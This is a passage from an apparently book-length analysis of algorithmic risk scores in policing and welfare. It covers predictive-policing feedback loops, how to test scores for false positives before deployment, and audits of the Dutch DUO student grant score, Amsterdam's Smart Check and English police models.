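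If crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the one with more crime eventually gets almost every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10% in district A and 11% in district B, B's share of patrols approaches 100%, although a proportional split would give it about 52%.

A larger gap shows the effect sooner. Suppose the police make 100 visits a week, divided in proportion to past records, and find a crime on 30% of visits to A and 20% of visits to B. Each district starts with ten records. On average, leaving out luck:

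| Week | Visits to A | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | A's share of all records afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 56% |
| 2 | 56 | 17 | 9 | 59% |
| 3 | 59 | 18 | 8 | 62% |
| 10 | 69 | 21 | 6 | 70% |

A proportional split would give A 60% of the police visits. A's share is close to that after two weeks and rises to about 80% after a year.

Ensign and colleagues also ran their model with drug-crime data from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share drifted to 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

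FRA ran its own simulation with two districts that had equal crime, one of which started with 80% of the patrols. When the police followed the proportions in their records, the split stayed at 80 to 20. When they used a basic machine learning model, the district that started with more patrols had all of them after about 40 weeks. Even when the patrols started evenly divided, the model eventually sent all of them to one district. Over ten runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times.

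In a more realistic version with 25 neighborhoods, five had higher recorded crime but the same true crime as the rest. After a simulated year, the software's estimates had risen for those five and fallen for the others. Limiting extreme predictions helped, and so did higher rates of reporting by residents. But if residents of one area reported a much larger share of crimes than residents of another, patrols could end up in the area with less crime.

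These simulations show what can happen when software makes every decision. FRA notes that real officers would step in, but they may not correct the loop. In a preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested 182 Colombian police captains. The captains could see the number of reported crimes and the share of crimes that residents reported in each of two fictitious neighborhoods, and then guessed which had more crime. For example, a neighborhood with 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate has 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a 50% rate has 200.

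The captains were right 77% of the time when the raw counts pointed to the correct answer, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates. In a version where their guesses affected how much crime was discovered in the next round, 37% of them kept overpredicting crime in the same area. Software that made the adjustment for them didn't help on average, because the captains who ignored reporting rates also overrode the software.

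### Random checks and whom they burden

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that requires no extra searches. Their method drops some of the crimes found in each district from the training data, in proportion to the district's share of police visits. Suppose 90 of 100 visits go to district A and 10 go to district B, and officers find a crime on 20% of visits to each. They find 18 crimes in A and two in B. Dropping 90% of the crimes in A and 10% of those in B leaves 1.8 for each, which correctly reflects their equal rates.

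In simulations, the correction kept estimates close to the true rates. But it assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, and it provides no information about districts or kinds of travelers that the police never check.

Random checks can correct the errors. An officer who goes to a randomly chosen district each day will eventually learn the true rates, because the choice no longer depends on past records. With a risk score, the police would check some people at random, whether or not the system had flagged them, and record every result, including searches that found nothing. The results would show how many targets the score misses and whether it beats chance, which Canada's border agency could not determine for its own scenarios.

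Checking people chosen at random from the whole public would be nearly useless, because the police would need about 200,000 checks, on average, to find one of the 50 unflagged couriers.

They would learn much more by sampling people who regularly cross the border. If they randomly checked 1,000 bus passengers and 1,000 drivers from that group, they should find about five couriers among each. Based on their old list, they would have expected nine among the bus passengers and one among the drivers, so this result would be good evidence that bus passengers did not deserve the extra attention.

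But about 1,990 of those 2,000 people would be innocent, and the police would have had no particular reason to suspect any of them. A lottery is easier to defend for an extra bag check at an airport, where being picked implies no accusation and the burden is spread thinly. Here, the useful lottery draws from people who resemble couriers, so the police would search about one in ten of the look-alikes, whom the score already singles out. US police also generally need reasonable suspicion to stop a driver, which a random draw cannot supply.

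The police could avoid adding to the total burden by replacing some flag-based searches with random ones. If they replaced 2,000, they would find about ten couriers in those searches instead of 20. They could also do the random checks at a desk, although a desk check may not reveal whether someone carries cash for a smuggling ring.

FRA recommends keeping a source of fresh data that the system's predictions don't influence. For couriers, the closest source might be arrests that began with an informant's tip. The police could check how many of those couriers the score had flagged beforehand, without searching anyone else. The result would still be incomplete, since informants may know about only some of the ring's couriers.

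## How to test for look-alike errors before deployment

Searches and arrests reveal a score's errors only after the police have begun to act on it. Much of the testing could happen before then, because anyone with the score and the records of some innocent people can count how many of those people it flags.

### The procedure

Suppose the police in the larger country have built the courier score but haven't used it yet. They could test it in eight steps:

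1. Write down which results would make them abandon the score.
2. For each feature, list the innocent people who would also have it.
3. Collect records from about 900 people in each of these groups. Use a third for training, a third for trying out changes and a third for one final test.
4. Fix the threshold, and measure what share of each group the score flags.
5. Retrain the model with the first third as negative examples, and check whether it still detects couriers.
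6. Add features that could clear innocent people, and measure again.
7. Run the score on live data without acting on any flag, and find out who the flagged people are.
8. Run the final test, and apply the rules from step 1.

For Mara's score, the list in step 2 might look like this:

| | Many cell towers | Overnight border trips | SIM changes | Mostly incoming calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
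| Truck drivers | Yes | Yes | Some | No |
| Journalists on the border beat | Yes | Some | Some | No |
| Seasonal farm workers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Couriers' relatives | No | Some | No | Some |

Interpreters match every feature, so the police should test the system on them first. Relatives match few of these features but would probably score high on a system that uses contacts. Developers working alone will miss some groups, so they should ask border officers, employers, unions and people whom the police have already stopped by mistake which groups to test.

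The results apply only to the threshold that the police tested. Lavender's users reportedly lowered theirs when they ran out of names, so any earlier measurement would no longer have applied. An agency that wants to be able to lower its threshold should test at the lowest one it will allow.

### What a small test can rule out

Suppose the score flags none of the 300 journalists in a test. If its true false positive rate for journalists were 1%, it would still flag none of them about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When a test produces no flags, dividing 3 by the number of people tested gives this upper limit approximately.

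A rate of 1% sounds harmless. But if it applied to all 20,000 look-alikes, the police would get 200 wrong flags from them, against 50 correct ones. Larger tests give tighter limits:

| Innocent people tested, none flagged | Highest plausible rate | Possible wrong flags among 20,000 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

Even a small test can expose a very bad score, though. The courier score flags 20% of look-alikes, so if the police had tested it on 30 interpreters, it would probably have flagged about six, and the chance of it flagging none was about 1 in 800. That test could have shown them the system's main problem. A test of 300 people with 60 flags would also have given them a fairly precise estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 25%.

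These limits assume that each person's result is independent of the others. If the 300 journalists work in 30 crews that travel together, the score will tend to flag a whole crew or nobody in it. In the worst case, the test provides only 30 independent observations and the limit is 9.5%. It is better to recruit one or two people from each of many newsrooms, and to keep colleagues in the same third of the data.

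Testing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one limit is too low. If the police test ten groups and each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance of at least one such error can be as high as 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, they can allow each limit only a 0.5% chance of being too low. The limit for 300 journalists with no flags then rises from 1% to about 1.75%.

### Whether the features can separate the groups

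If the score fails, the natural remedy is to retrain it with look-alikes among the negative examples. The developer has to give them extra weight, because 300 interpreters among 100,000 random phones would barely affect the result. Retraining can turn out in two very different ways:

| | Couriers flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| After, if the features can separate them | 45% | 1% | 45 |
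| After, if they cannot | 5% | 2% | 2.5 |

In the last row, wrong flags have fallen by 90%, and detection has fallen by the same proportion, as it did with the strict reviewer of phone logs. A developer might report the fall in wrong flags as a success, but the loss of detection means the police need a different kind of evidence or should give up the score.

Testers can spot a collapse in the detection rate even with few known targets. If they know of 20 couriers, they can use leave-one-out testing, as SKYNET's analysts did. Finding nine of the 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 68% for the detection rate, while finding one gives an interval of about 0.1% to 25%. Testers could therefore distinguish a detection rate of 45% from one of 5%, but not from one of 50%.

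Exonerating features, such as regular calls to a registered aid office, come next, and they need the same test as incriminating ones.

### Running silently and stopping

During a silent run, the software scores real people but nobody investigates them. In the running example, it would produce 5,048 flags. A separate team could draw 200 of these at random and find out what the flagged people do for a living. About 158 of them would be interpreters, aid workers or traders, so the team would notice the pattern even if nobody had put those groups on the list.

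The team would have to look into the lives of 200 people, nearly all of them innocent, so it should collect only the data it needs and delete that data afterward. It also needs a rule for handling any strong evidence of a crime it finds. An outside body could hold the names, which would keep the police from turning the test into an investigation whenever a name interested them.

The rules for stopping have to be set before testing begins because people who have spent two years on a system will find reasons to accept almost any result. The police could decide, for example, to abandon the score if the highest plausible false-flag rate for any listed group exceeds 1%, or if retraining leaves the ratio of detection to false flags below 20. The right limits depend on how much harm a flag does, so somebody other than the developer should choose them.

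A score that is revised and retested until it passes may pass by chance. If the true flag rate for journalists is 1%, a single test of 300 journalists has a 5% chance of producing no flags. A developer who makes 20 changes that don't lower that rate, and tests each on 300 new journalists, has a 63% chance of getting at least one test with no flags. The last third of the records should therefore stay sealed until the final test.

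### Finding groups nobody listed

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a group that is easy to see when two are combined. Suppose the score flags 10% of men who cross the border by bus and 10% of women who cross by car, but nobody else. If the four combinations of sex and transport are equally common, the rate is 5% for men, women, bus passengers and car travelers, so comparing by sex or transport alone shows no difference.

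In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" and propose *subgroup auditing*, a search through many overlapping groups for the one that the system treats worst. The search can't be done by hand, because even ten yes-or-no characteristics, each of which may be present, absent or ignored, produce about 59,000 possible groups.

Kearns and colleagues treat the search for such groups as a learning problem. An auditor takes people known to be innocent and trains a second model to predict which of them the score flags, using facts such as occupation, region and family ties. If the second model succeeds, the people it picks out form a candidate group, and the auditor checks how often the score flags new people who fit that group. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst group can be extremely hard in principle, but ordinary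 learning software often does well enough in practice.

Their measure must be changed to protect small groups, because it multiplies the gap between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. For the look-alikes in the courier example, the gap is about 20 percentage points and the share is 0.2%, so the weighted gap is 0.04 points. An auditor who tolerates one point would never object to this score, because its false positive rate for the whole public is only 0.05%. The weighting avoids false alarms about groups too small to measure, but here it is better to avoid them by collecting extra records from suspected look-alikes.

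*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Multicalibration* (2018), addresses a different error. A score is calibrated if its probabilities are right on average, so that 1% of the people with a 1% score are targets. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a large collection. About 1% of all flagged people in the courier example are couriers. But suppose that five of the 50 flagged couriers hold a border job as cover:

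| | Flagged | Couriers among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with border jobs | 4,005 | 5 | 0.12% |
| Everyone else | 1,043 | 45 | 4.3% |

The method looks for a group whose average score is wrong, corrects the scores in that group, and repeats until it finds no large errors. Here it would lower the scores of people with border jobs and raise everyone else's. Police who started at the top of the new list would find 45 couriers among the first 1,043 people. But they would need to know people's jobs, and to estimate shares as small as 0.12%, they would need far more known couriers than they have.

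An auditor can also use software to form the groups by clustering people who resemble one another and have similar error rates. Researchers tried a closely related method on a Dutch student grant score. The score's complete rules are public, which makes it the best case for seeing how such an audit works.

### The Dutch student grant score

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays it, used a score to look for students who claimed this grant while living at home. DUO scored more than 350,000 students, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

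DUO calculated the score with simple arithmetic. It gave points for a combination of the student's age and the distance to their parents' address, then multiplied them by a factor for the type of education. Some students over 20 also got up to 30 extra points because of when they had registered. Scores of 60 or more counted as high risk. An 18-year-old in the lowest level of vocational education who lived 500 meters from their parents got 100 × 1.2 = 120 points, which DUO classed as "very high" risk. A 22-year-old at a university 100 km away got 15 × 0.8 = 12 points, or "very low" risk.

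Staff then chose students from the list by hand, and an outside firm visited their homes. DUO could reclaim the grant and impose a fine. In 2023 journalists reported that the checks fell mostly on students with a migration background, although the score did not use ethnicity or origin.

DUO couldn't check this itself because it didn't record where students' families came from. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, did have that information. It matched the students to its own records and released only totals, such as how many high-risk students were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by a Dutch nonprofit, used the totals to follow the students through each stage. These are the figures for 2014:

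| | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22% |
| Marked high risk by the score | 42,800 | 36% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 46% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, 6.2 times as likely to be picked by staff and three times as likely to get a visit that found nothing.

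Two of the three features, education level and distance from parents, explain the difference in scores. At the lowest level of vocational education, 63% of the grant recipients had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. The share was 42% among students who lived within 1 km of their parents and 11% among those more than 50 km away. Age had the opposite effect, because DUO gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background tended to be older. This effect was too small to cancel the other two.

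The human stage made the gap much wider. Among students whom the score had marked as high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced and suggested that their instructions might be responsible. For example, staff treated student houses as low risk, but students with a migration background were less likely to live in one, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background*. The rule was therefore less likely to clear innocent students from that group.

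In the same table, about 60% of the visits to students with a non-European background led to a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of the visits to everyone else. A defender of DUO could argue from this that the selection was more precise for the group it burdened most, but the findings are open to doubt. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that a few conversations with neighbors could be enough to take away a grant, and that DUO lost one in four of the court cases students brought. The audit could not check the visits for bias, and DUO's random samples were too small to show whether actual misuse differed between the groups. High precision also would not have spared honest students the additional needless visits they faced because of where they lived and studied.

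An overall average can conceal the problem. In 2019, among students whose distance from their parents was known, the score marked about 48% of those with a non-European background as high risk and 34% of everyone else. Yet across all students, those with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score. Many of them were refugees or other immigrants whose parents' address was unknown, and the score gave zero points to anyone without a known distance.

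### What the clustering tool recovered

Most auditors cannot get a national statistics office to match their data. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested whether software could find the disadvantaged students without any information about their origins. They gave it the three features and the high-risk label for the 214,599 students whom the score could rate in 2014. It works like this:

1. Set aside 20% of the students for testing, and put the rest in one cluster.
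2. Pick the cluster in which the label varies most. A cluster where half the students are high risk varies more than one where nearly all or nearly none are.
3. Split it in two. The software finds two typical students, each with a common education type, age band and distance band, and assigns everyone to the one they share more features with.
4. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough.
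5. Repeat until no cluster can be split further.
6. Assign the students who were set aside to the nearest cluster, and test whether each cluster's high-risk rate differs from everyone else's.

The last step matters because the software searches for differences and will find some by chance. In simulations with no real bias, the clusters differed on the data used to create them, but the differences disappeared on new data. Holstege and colleagues also used a stricter standard of proof because they were testing several clusters at once.

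The software found three clusters. The last column comes from the national statistics, which the researchers added afterward:

| Typical students | Students | High risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational education, close to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

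The software found a group with an unusually large share of the students whom DUO had disadvantaged. It could not identify what the group's members had in common beyond the three features, so a person still had to suspect a link to migration and find data to confirm it. The cluster could also raise concerns besides migration, since Amnesty International concluded in *Netherlands* that DUO had discriminated by social and economic position as well as race.

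DUO calculated the score from the same three features, so a high-risk cluster of vocational students living near their parents largely repeats the scoring rules, which anyone could have read in DUO's points table. The software would be more useful for a model like SKYNET's random forest, which had no such table.

It also measured who got a high score without checking which of those scores were wrong. DUO had reached a conclusion about only 3,179 of the students. The clusters also depend on the settings. An earlier run by Algorithm Audit required at least 25,000 students per cluster, and its highest-risk cluster contained nobody from the lowest vocational level, where the share of students with a non-European background was greatest.

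For the 2014 data, Holstege and colleagues tried no minimum cluster size below 5,000 students, so a group of 300 journalists could never have formed its own cluster. To search for look-alikes, an auditor would need smaller clusters, a record of which flags were wrong, and facts that the score doesn't use, such as people's jobs.

### What DUO could have checked in advance

The audit came 12 years after DUO started using the score. In the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament, the education minister set aside €61 million to undo the damage. About €47 million was to reverse fines and repayments for some 10,000 students, and €14 million was for administration. A court had just thrown out DUO's evidence in one case because the selection was discriminatory. The minister expected other courts to do the same, so students who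 had cheated would also get their money back.

The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) has since added to the bill an expected €80 million for damages, about half of it for administration. Students who had a visit but no penalty are to be offered €500, and those with a penalty €2,000 plus interest. By comparison, the outside investigation of the checks took about half a year.

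DUO could have done much of that work before 2012:

| Check | What it required | Possible before use? |
|---|---|---|
| List honest reasons for living near one's parents | The points table | Yes |
| Compare high-risk rates by origin | Trial scores and official totals | Yes |
| Cluster students by score | Trial scores | Yes, although this software came later |
| See whether the features predict misuse | Home visits to random students | Yes, in a trial |
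| See whether staff widen the gap | Staff choosing from real files | Yes, without visiting anyone |
| Count needless visits | Home visits | Only in a trial |

The second row alone would have shown the twofold difference, and it requires no knowledge of who was cheating. DUO could also have done the trials. It tested the risk-based method between 2009 and 2012 by visiting as many as 4,000 students, and could have chosen some of them at random.

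DUO did take random samples in 2014 and 2017, which gave it evidence against two of its three features while it was still using them. When investigators analyzed the samples years later, they found that age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. Distance predicted it to some extent, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, the Dutch data protection authority found that the features rested on "experience and common sense".

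Since June 2023, DUO has selected students for checks at random. The Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) describes plans for a new risk model, starting with a secure environment for testing it on past checks. After a motion by member of parliament Ergin (*Motie van het lid Ergin*, 2026), outsiders are also to review the new checking process for bias before DUO introduces it.

Cursor's *State Commission* reports that a Dutch state commission on discrimination wants the government to stop profiling people with data and instead check everyone or a random sample. That is realistic for student grants. DUO found misuse by about 1 in 200 recipients in 2014, and it has successfully tried asking random students to send in a lease or similar proof, which is much less intrusive than a visit. The commission's approach would not work for the cash couriers, who are too rare for random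 checks to find.

### Four obstacles

**Too few known targets.** An agency with seven known couriers can't measure its detection rate well, but its measure of how many journalists it flags can be just as accurate as that of an agency with 7,000. It should therefore still test for false positives. For detection, it should plan around the low end of the confidence interval. If it can't show that the score beats a simple alternative even on a generous reading of the results, it has no case for using the score. The Dutch education ministry has this problem now because it lacks enough reliable data on past checks to validate a new model.

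Outside testing need not help smugglers avoid detection, because testers can work without keeping copies of confidential material. Algorithm Audit viewed DUO's documents on the agency's own platform and never had copies. A police force could give cleared testers the same kind of access, then publish each group's false positive rate but not the score's features or weights. Smugglers might learn that the score flags many interpreters, but they wouldn't learn how to lower their own scores.

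A police file of journalists' phone records would be dangerous even if it were meant only to protect journalists, because it would reveal their sources. It is safer for a phone company or statistics office to run the score on volunteers' records and return only the number of flags. Journalists with the most sensitive sources are the least likely to volunteer, so the true flag rate could be higher than the measured one.

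The usual rules for protecting privacy in small groups can make the measurement too imprecise. If an office withholds any count below ten, the police can't tell whether the score flagged none of the 300 journalists or nine. The true rate of flagging could plausibly be as high as 1% in the first case and about 5% in the second. The office could instead report only whether the group's result exceeded a limit the police had set beforehand.

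**Invented test cases.** A developer who cannot get real records might generate 10,000 artificial journalists. If their habits are realistic and the score flags many of them, the developer has good reason to worry. If it flags none, the rule of three gives a highest plausible rate of 0.03%, but only for journalists who behave as the developer imagined. For example, a developer who doesn't know that reporters swap SIM cards at the border will leave that habit out, so the test won't show whether the score flags reporters who do it.

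A few real records are a useful check on the artificial ones. If the score flags three of 30 real journalists, the share of all journalists it would flag is probably between 2% and 27%, and no number of unflagged artificial cases can offset that result. Artificial cases are most useful early on, for finding mistakes with little effort before anyone asks real people for their data, but they shouldn't be enough to approve a score.

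## What tests before deployment have found, and which laws require them

DUO's audit came years after the damage, but Amsterdam tested its score, Smart Check, before adopting it. Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city gave journalists the code, the documents and a way to check the results.

### Amsterdam's welfare score

In Amsterdam, caseworkers review welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate, with fewer investigations and a larger share that found errors.

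Testing a welfare score is easier than testing a surveillance score because faulty applications are far more common than couriers, and investigators can often establish the truth from documents. But both scores use training data from earlier suspicion, behavioral proxies, a threshold and a human check. A police force would face Amsterdam's problems with fewer known targets and less certainty about who is innocent.

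Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid likely proxies such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

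Amsterdam's developers trained their welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. SKYNET's analysts had used random people as negative examples, but even Amsterdam's negative examples were people who had seemed suspicious enough to investigate. The model therefore learned little about ordinary applications, which were most of the cases it would have to score.

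Amsterdam's labels were also a problem, because the city admitted that they depended on subjective judgment. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the training data in seven well-known data sets, then tested the resulting models on undamaged data. Removing members of a disadvantaged group did less harm than researchers usually assume. Wrong labels for that group could do much more harm, especially when other features revealed who belonged to it. Amsterdam had no undamaged data to test on, so if staff judged some groups more harshly, the same bias could distort both the model and the test.

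For its first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, while caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Few agencies measure their staff's errors this way, and without that comparison the city could not have known whether the model made things better or worse.

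### Why the fairness measures disagree

Lighthouse Reports gives error rates for the original model. Converted to 1,000 applicants in each group, they look like this:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

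Among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag non-Dutch applicants as Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong more often about the Dutch ones. Both comparisons come from the same table, so a critic and a defender of the model could each cite it accurately.

The numbers are tied together by arithmetic:

false positive rate = detection rate × (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × (false discovery rate / precision)

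In the table, 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. If an engineer adjusted the model so that it caught half of the faulty applications in each group and two-thirds of its flags were right in each group, the formula would give a false positive rate of 22% for Dutch applicants and 37% for the others. The engineer could equalize those rates only by letting the detection rate or the precision differ between the groups.

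No useful score can equalize all three measures if the true base rates differ between the groups and the score makes mistakes. But a bad score can be unfair to the same group on several measures at once, and fixing it would improve them all. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it argues that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another.

It isn't clear that the true base rates differed. The 47% and 60% figures depend on whom caseworkers had investigated and how staff judged them. Both are also far above the 7% of applications that caseworkers normally flagged, so they can't describe ordinary applicants. If 7% of applications in both groups deserved investigation and the model kept the same detection and false positive rates, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong in each group, slightly more for non-Dutch applicants, and the defender's argument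 would no longer hold.

The city chose a fourth measure, the share of *everyone* in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. This was 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants. The city's aim of spreading needless investigations evenly was reasonable, but two groups can be equal on this measure even when people with nothing to find are flagged more often in one group than in the other. If the model wrongly flagged 150 of the 1,000 people in each group, the city would have met its goal, but the model would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to find and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

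The choice is easier when targets are rare. The score that flagged Mara had a precision of 1.6%. In a group where couriers are twice as common, its precision would be 3.1% at the same detection and false positive rates. Nearly every flag is wrong in both groups, so police have little reason to equalize precision. An innocent person's risk of a search depends on the false positive rate, and the city's measure gives almost the same result as that rate when nearly everyone is innocent.

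### The correction and the pilot

To remove the bias against migrants, the city *reweighted* the training data, making some examples count more than others. Suppose the data contain 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and 400 of the Western and 600 of the non-Western applicants are labeled worth investigating. Developers can count each of the 400 as 1.25 people and each of the 600 as 0.83, then reverse those weights for the applicants without the label. After weighting, half of each group is labeled worth investigating, so features that merely reveal where someone comes from help the model less.

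It worked on the existing data. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and in internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked for that, and the journalists found it later.

In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals.

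The model flagged too many people because its developers had trained it on data in which suspicious cases were far too common. The threshold of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants, and raising it would have reduced the excess flags.

Nobody has fully explained why the correction passed its test on old records and then failed on new ones. Chance may account for some of the reversal. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 22% of them and 18% of the men, a gap that large would appear about one time in 20 even with no real difference. The applicants may also have changed since the earlier data were collected.

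In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, although the project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy, far less than the €141 million that the Dutch government has budgeted or expects to pay over DUO's score.

The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, had opposed Smart Check from the start, arguing that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that stopping the pilot returned the screening to caseworkers, whom the city's own test had also found biased. His objection is reasonable, and Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its staff's biases. But the pilot gave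 no reason to think that the software would have been an improvement.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, marks the system "out of use" but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff. The entry omits the most important result.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an unusual arrangement that let reporters check the city's account. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned only totals. The city could have falsified the totals, though the reporters saw no sign of that. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. Any agency that uses this arrangement should save the exact data and code behind each test.

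### Police scores in England

West Midlands Police came close to using a scoring tool with a much more basic fault. The tool, part of a project by eight police forces and the National Crime Agency, was supposed to predict who would commit a first act of serious violence with a gun or knife. In November 2019, a briefing published by the elected commissioner who oversees the force described the tool as "nearly ready" (West Midlands PCC, 2019).

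The developers had planned sensible tests. According to slides from the West Midlands PCC (2019), they trained the model on 70% of the people with a crime recorded before 2014, then tested it on the other 30% and on people with crimes recorded from 2014 to 2016. They believed that 54 of every 100 people the model rated high risk in the West Midlands would go on to commit such an offense, and 74 of every 100 in West Yorkshire.

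In the West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2020), the developers told the force's ethics committee that a coding flaw had made those figures unreliable and that true precision was "significantly lower". Futurism put it below 20%. Testing on separate people is good practice but can't protect against a mistake in the code that prepares the data or counts the results, though having a second team write that code independently might.

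After fixing the flaw, the developers improved precision by having the model predict any serious violence, whether or not it was a first offense or involved a weapon. About 1.9% of the roughly 400,000 people in the data would commit such an offense within two years. The developers thought they could identify 2,000 people of whom at least 600 (30%) would, about 16 times the base rate. But many of the highest-scoring people were already well known to the police, so identifying them was less useful than predicting first offenses would have been.

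The developers also compared the model with an existing police method. In a rerun on old data, the police method picked 65 people, of whom 24 later committed serious violence. The model rated 29 of the 65 as elevated risk. Of those 29, 13 (45%) committed serious violence, compared with 11 (31%) of the other 36, but with groups this small, chance could easily produce the difference. The developers called the results preliminary and said the model wasn't ready. The West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022) lists the model as paused.

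The committee asked the developers of a different tool, designed to find people involved in modern slavery, to state how many people it would identify, how many of those it would identify falsely, and how many it would miss. A commander can act more sensibly on those three counts than on a percentage labeled "accuracy".

Avon and Somerset Police, in southwest England, had much less outside scrutiny. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, describe at least 23 models that the force created. An auditing firm reviewed performance data for 13 of them and found that most had low precision. Fewer than one in ten people flagged by a burglary model would have offended, although the force said it never deployed that model. The force has an ethics group, presumably responsible for finding potential ethical issues in the models,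 but the group had never met because, according to the force, no model had raised any.

The force did compare average scores for white people and people of color and found no significant difference. But groups with similar averages can still be flagged at very different rates. If everyone in one group scores 50, and half of another group scores 20 while the other half scores 80, both groups average 50. A threshold of 70 would flag nobody in the first group and half of the second.

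A model needs a new test when its data changes, just as it does when its threshold changes. One of the models rated children's risk of sexual exploitation using police and council records, until the police stopped using the council's data so that they could score children across a wider area. Staff then noticed that vulnerable children were missing from the results, and Bristol's council stopped using the model by mid-2023. Reviewers who wanted to test it could not find its source code.

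Britain's Ministry of Justice has also worked on predicting which convicted offenders will commit serious violence. Engadget's *UK is going full Minority Report with 'murder prediction' research* reports that the ministry says the project is only for research and has promised a report. In *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, the campaign group Statewatch says it expects the model to magnify existing discrimination. The ministry could test that claim by publishing error rates for each group before anyone uses a score.

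### What the EU's AI Act requires

No AI law required Amsterdam to run its tests. The EU's AI Act, which began taking effect in stages in 2025, now bans some crime-prediction systems and will require testing of others.

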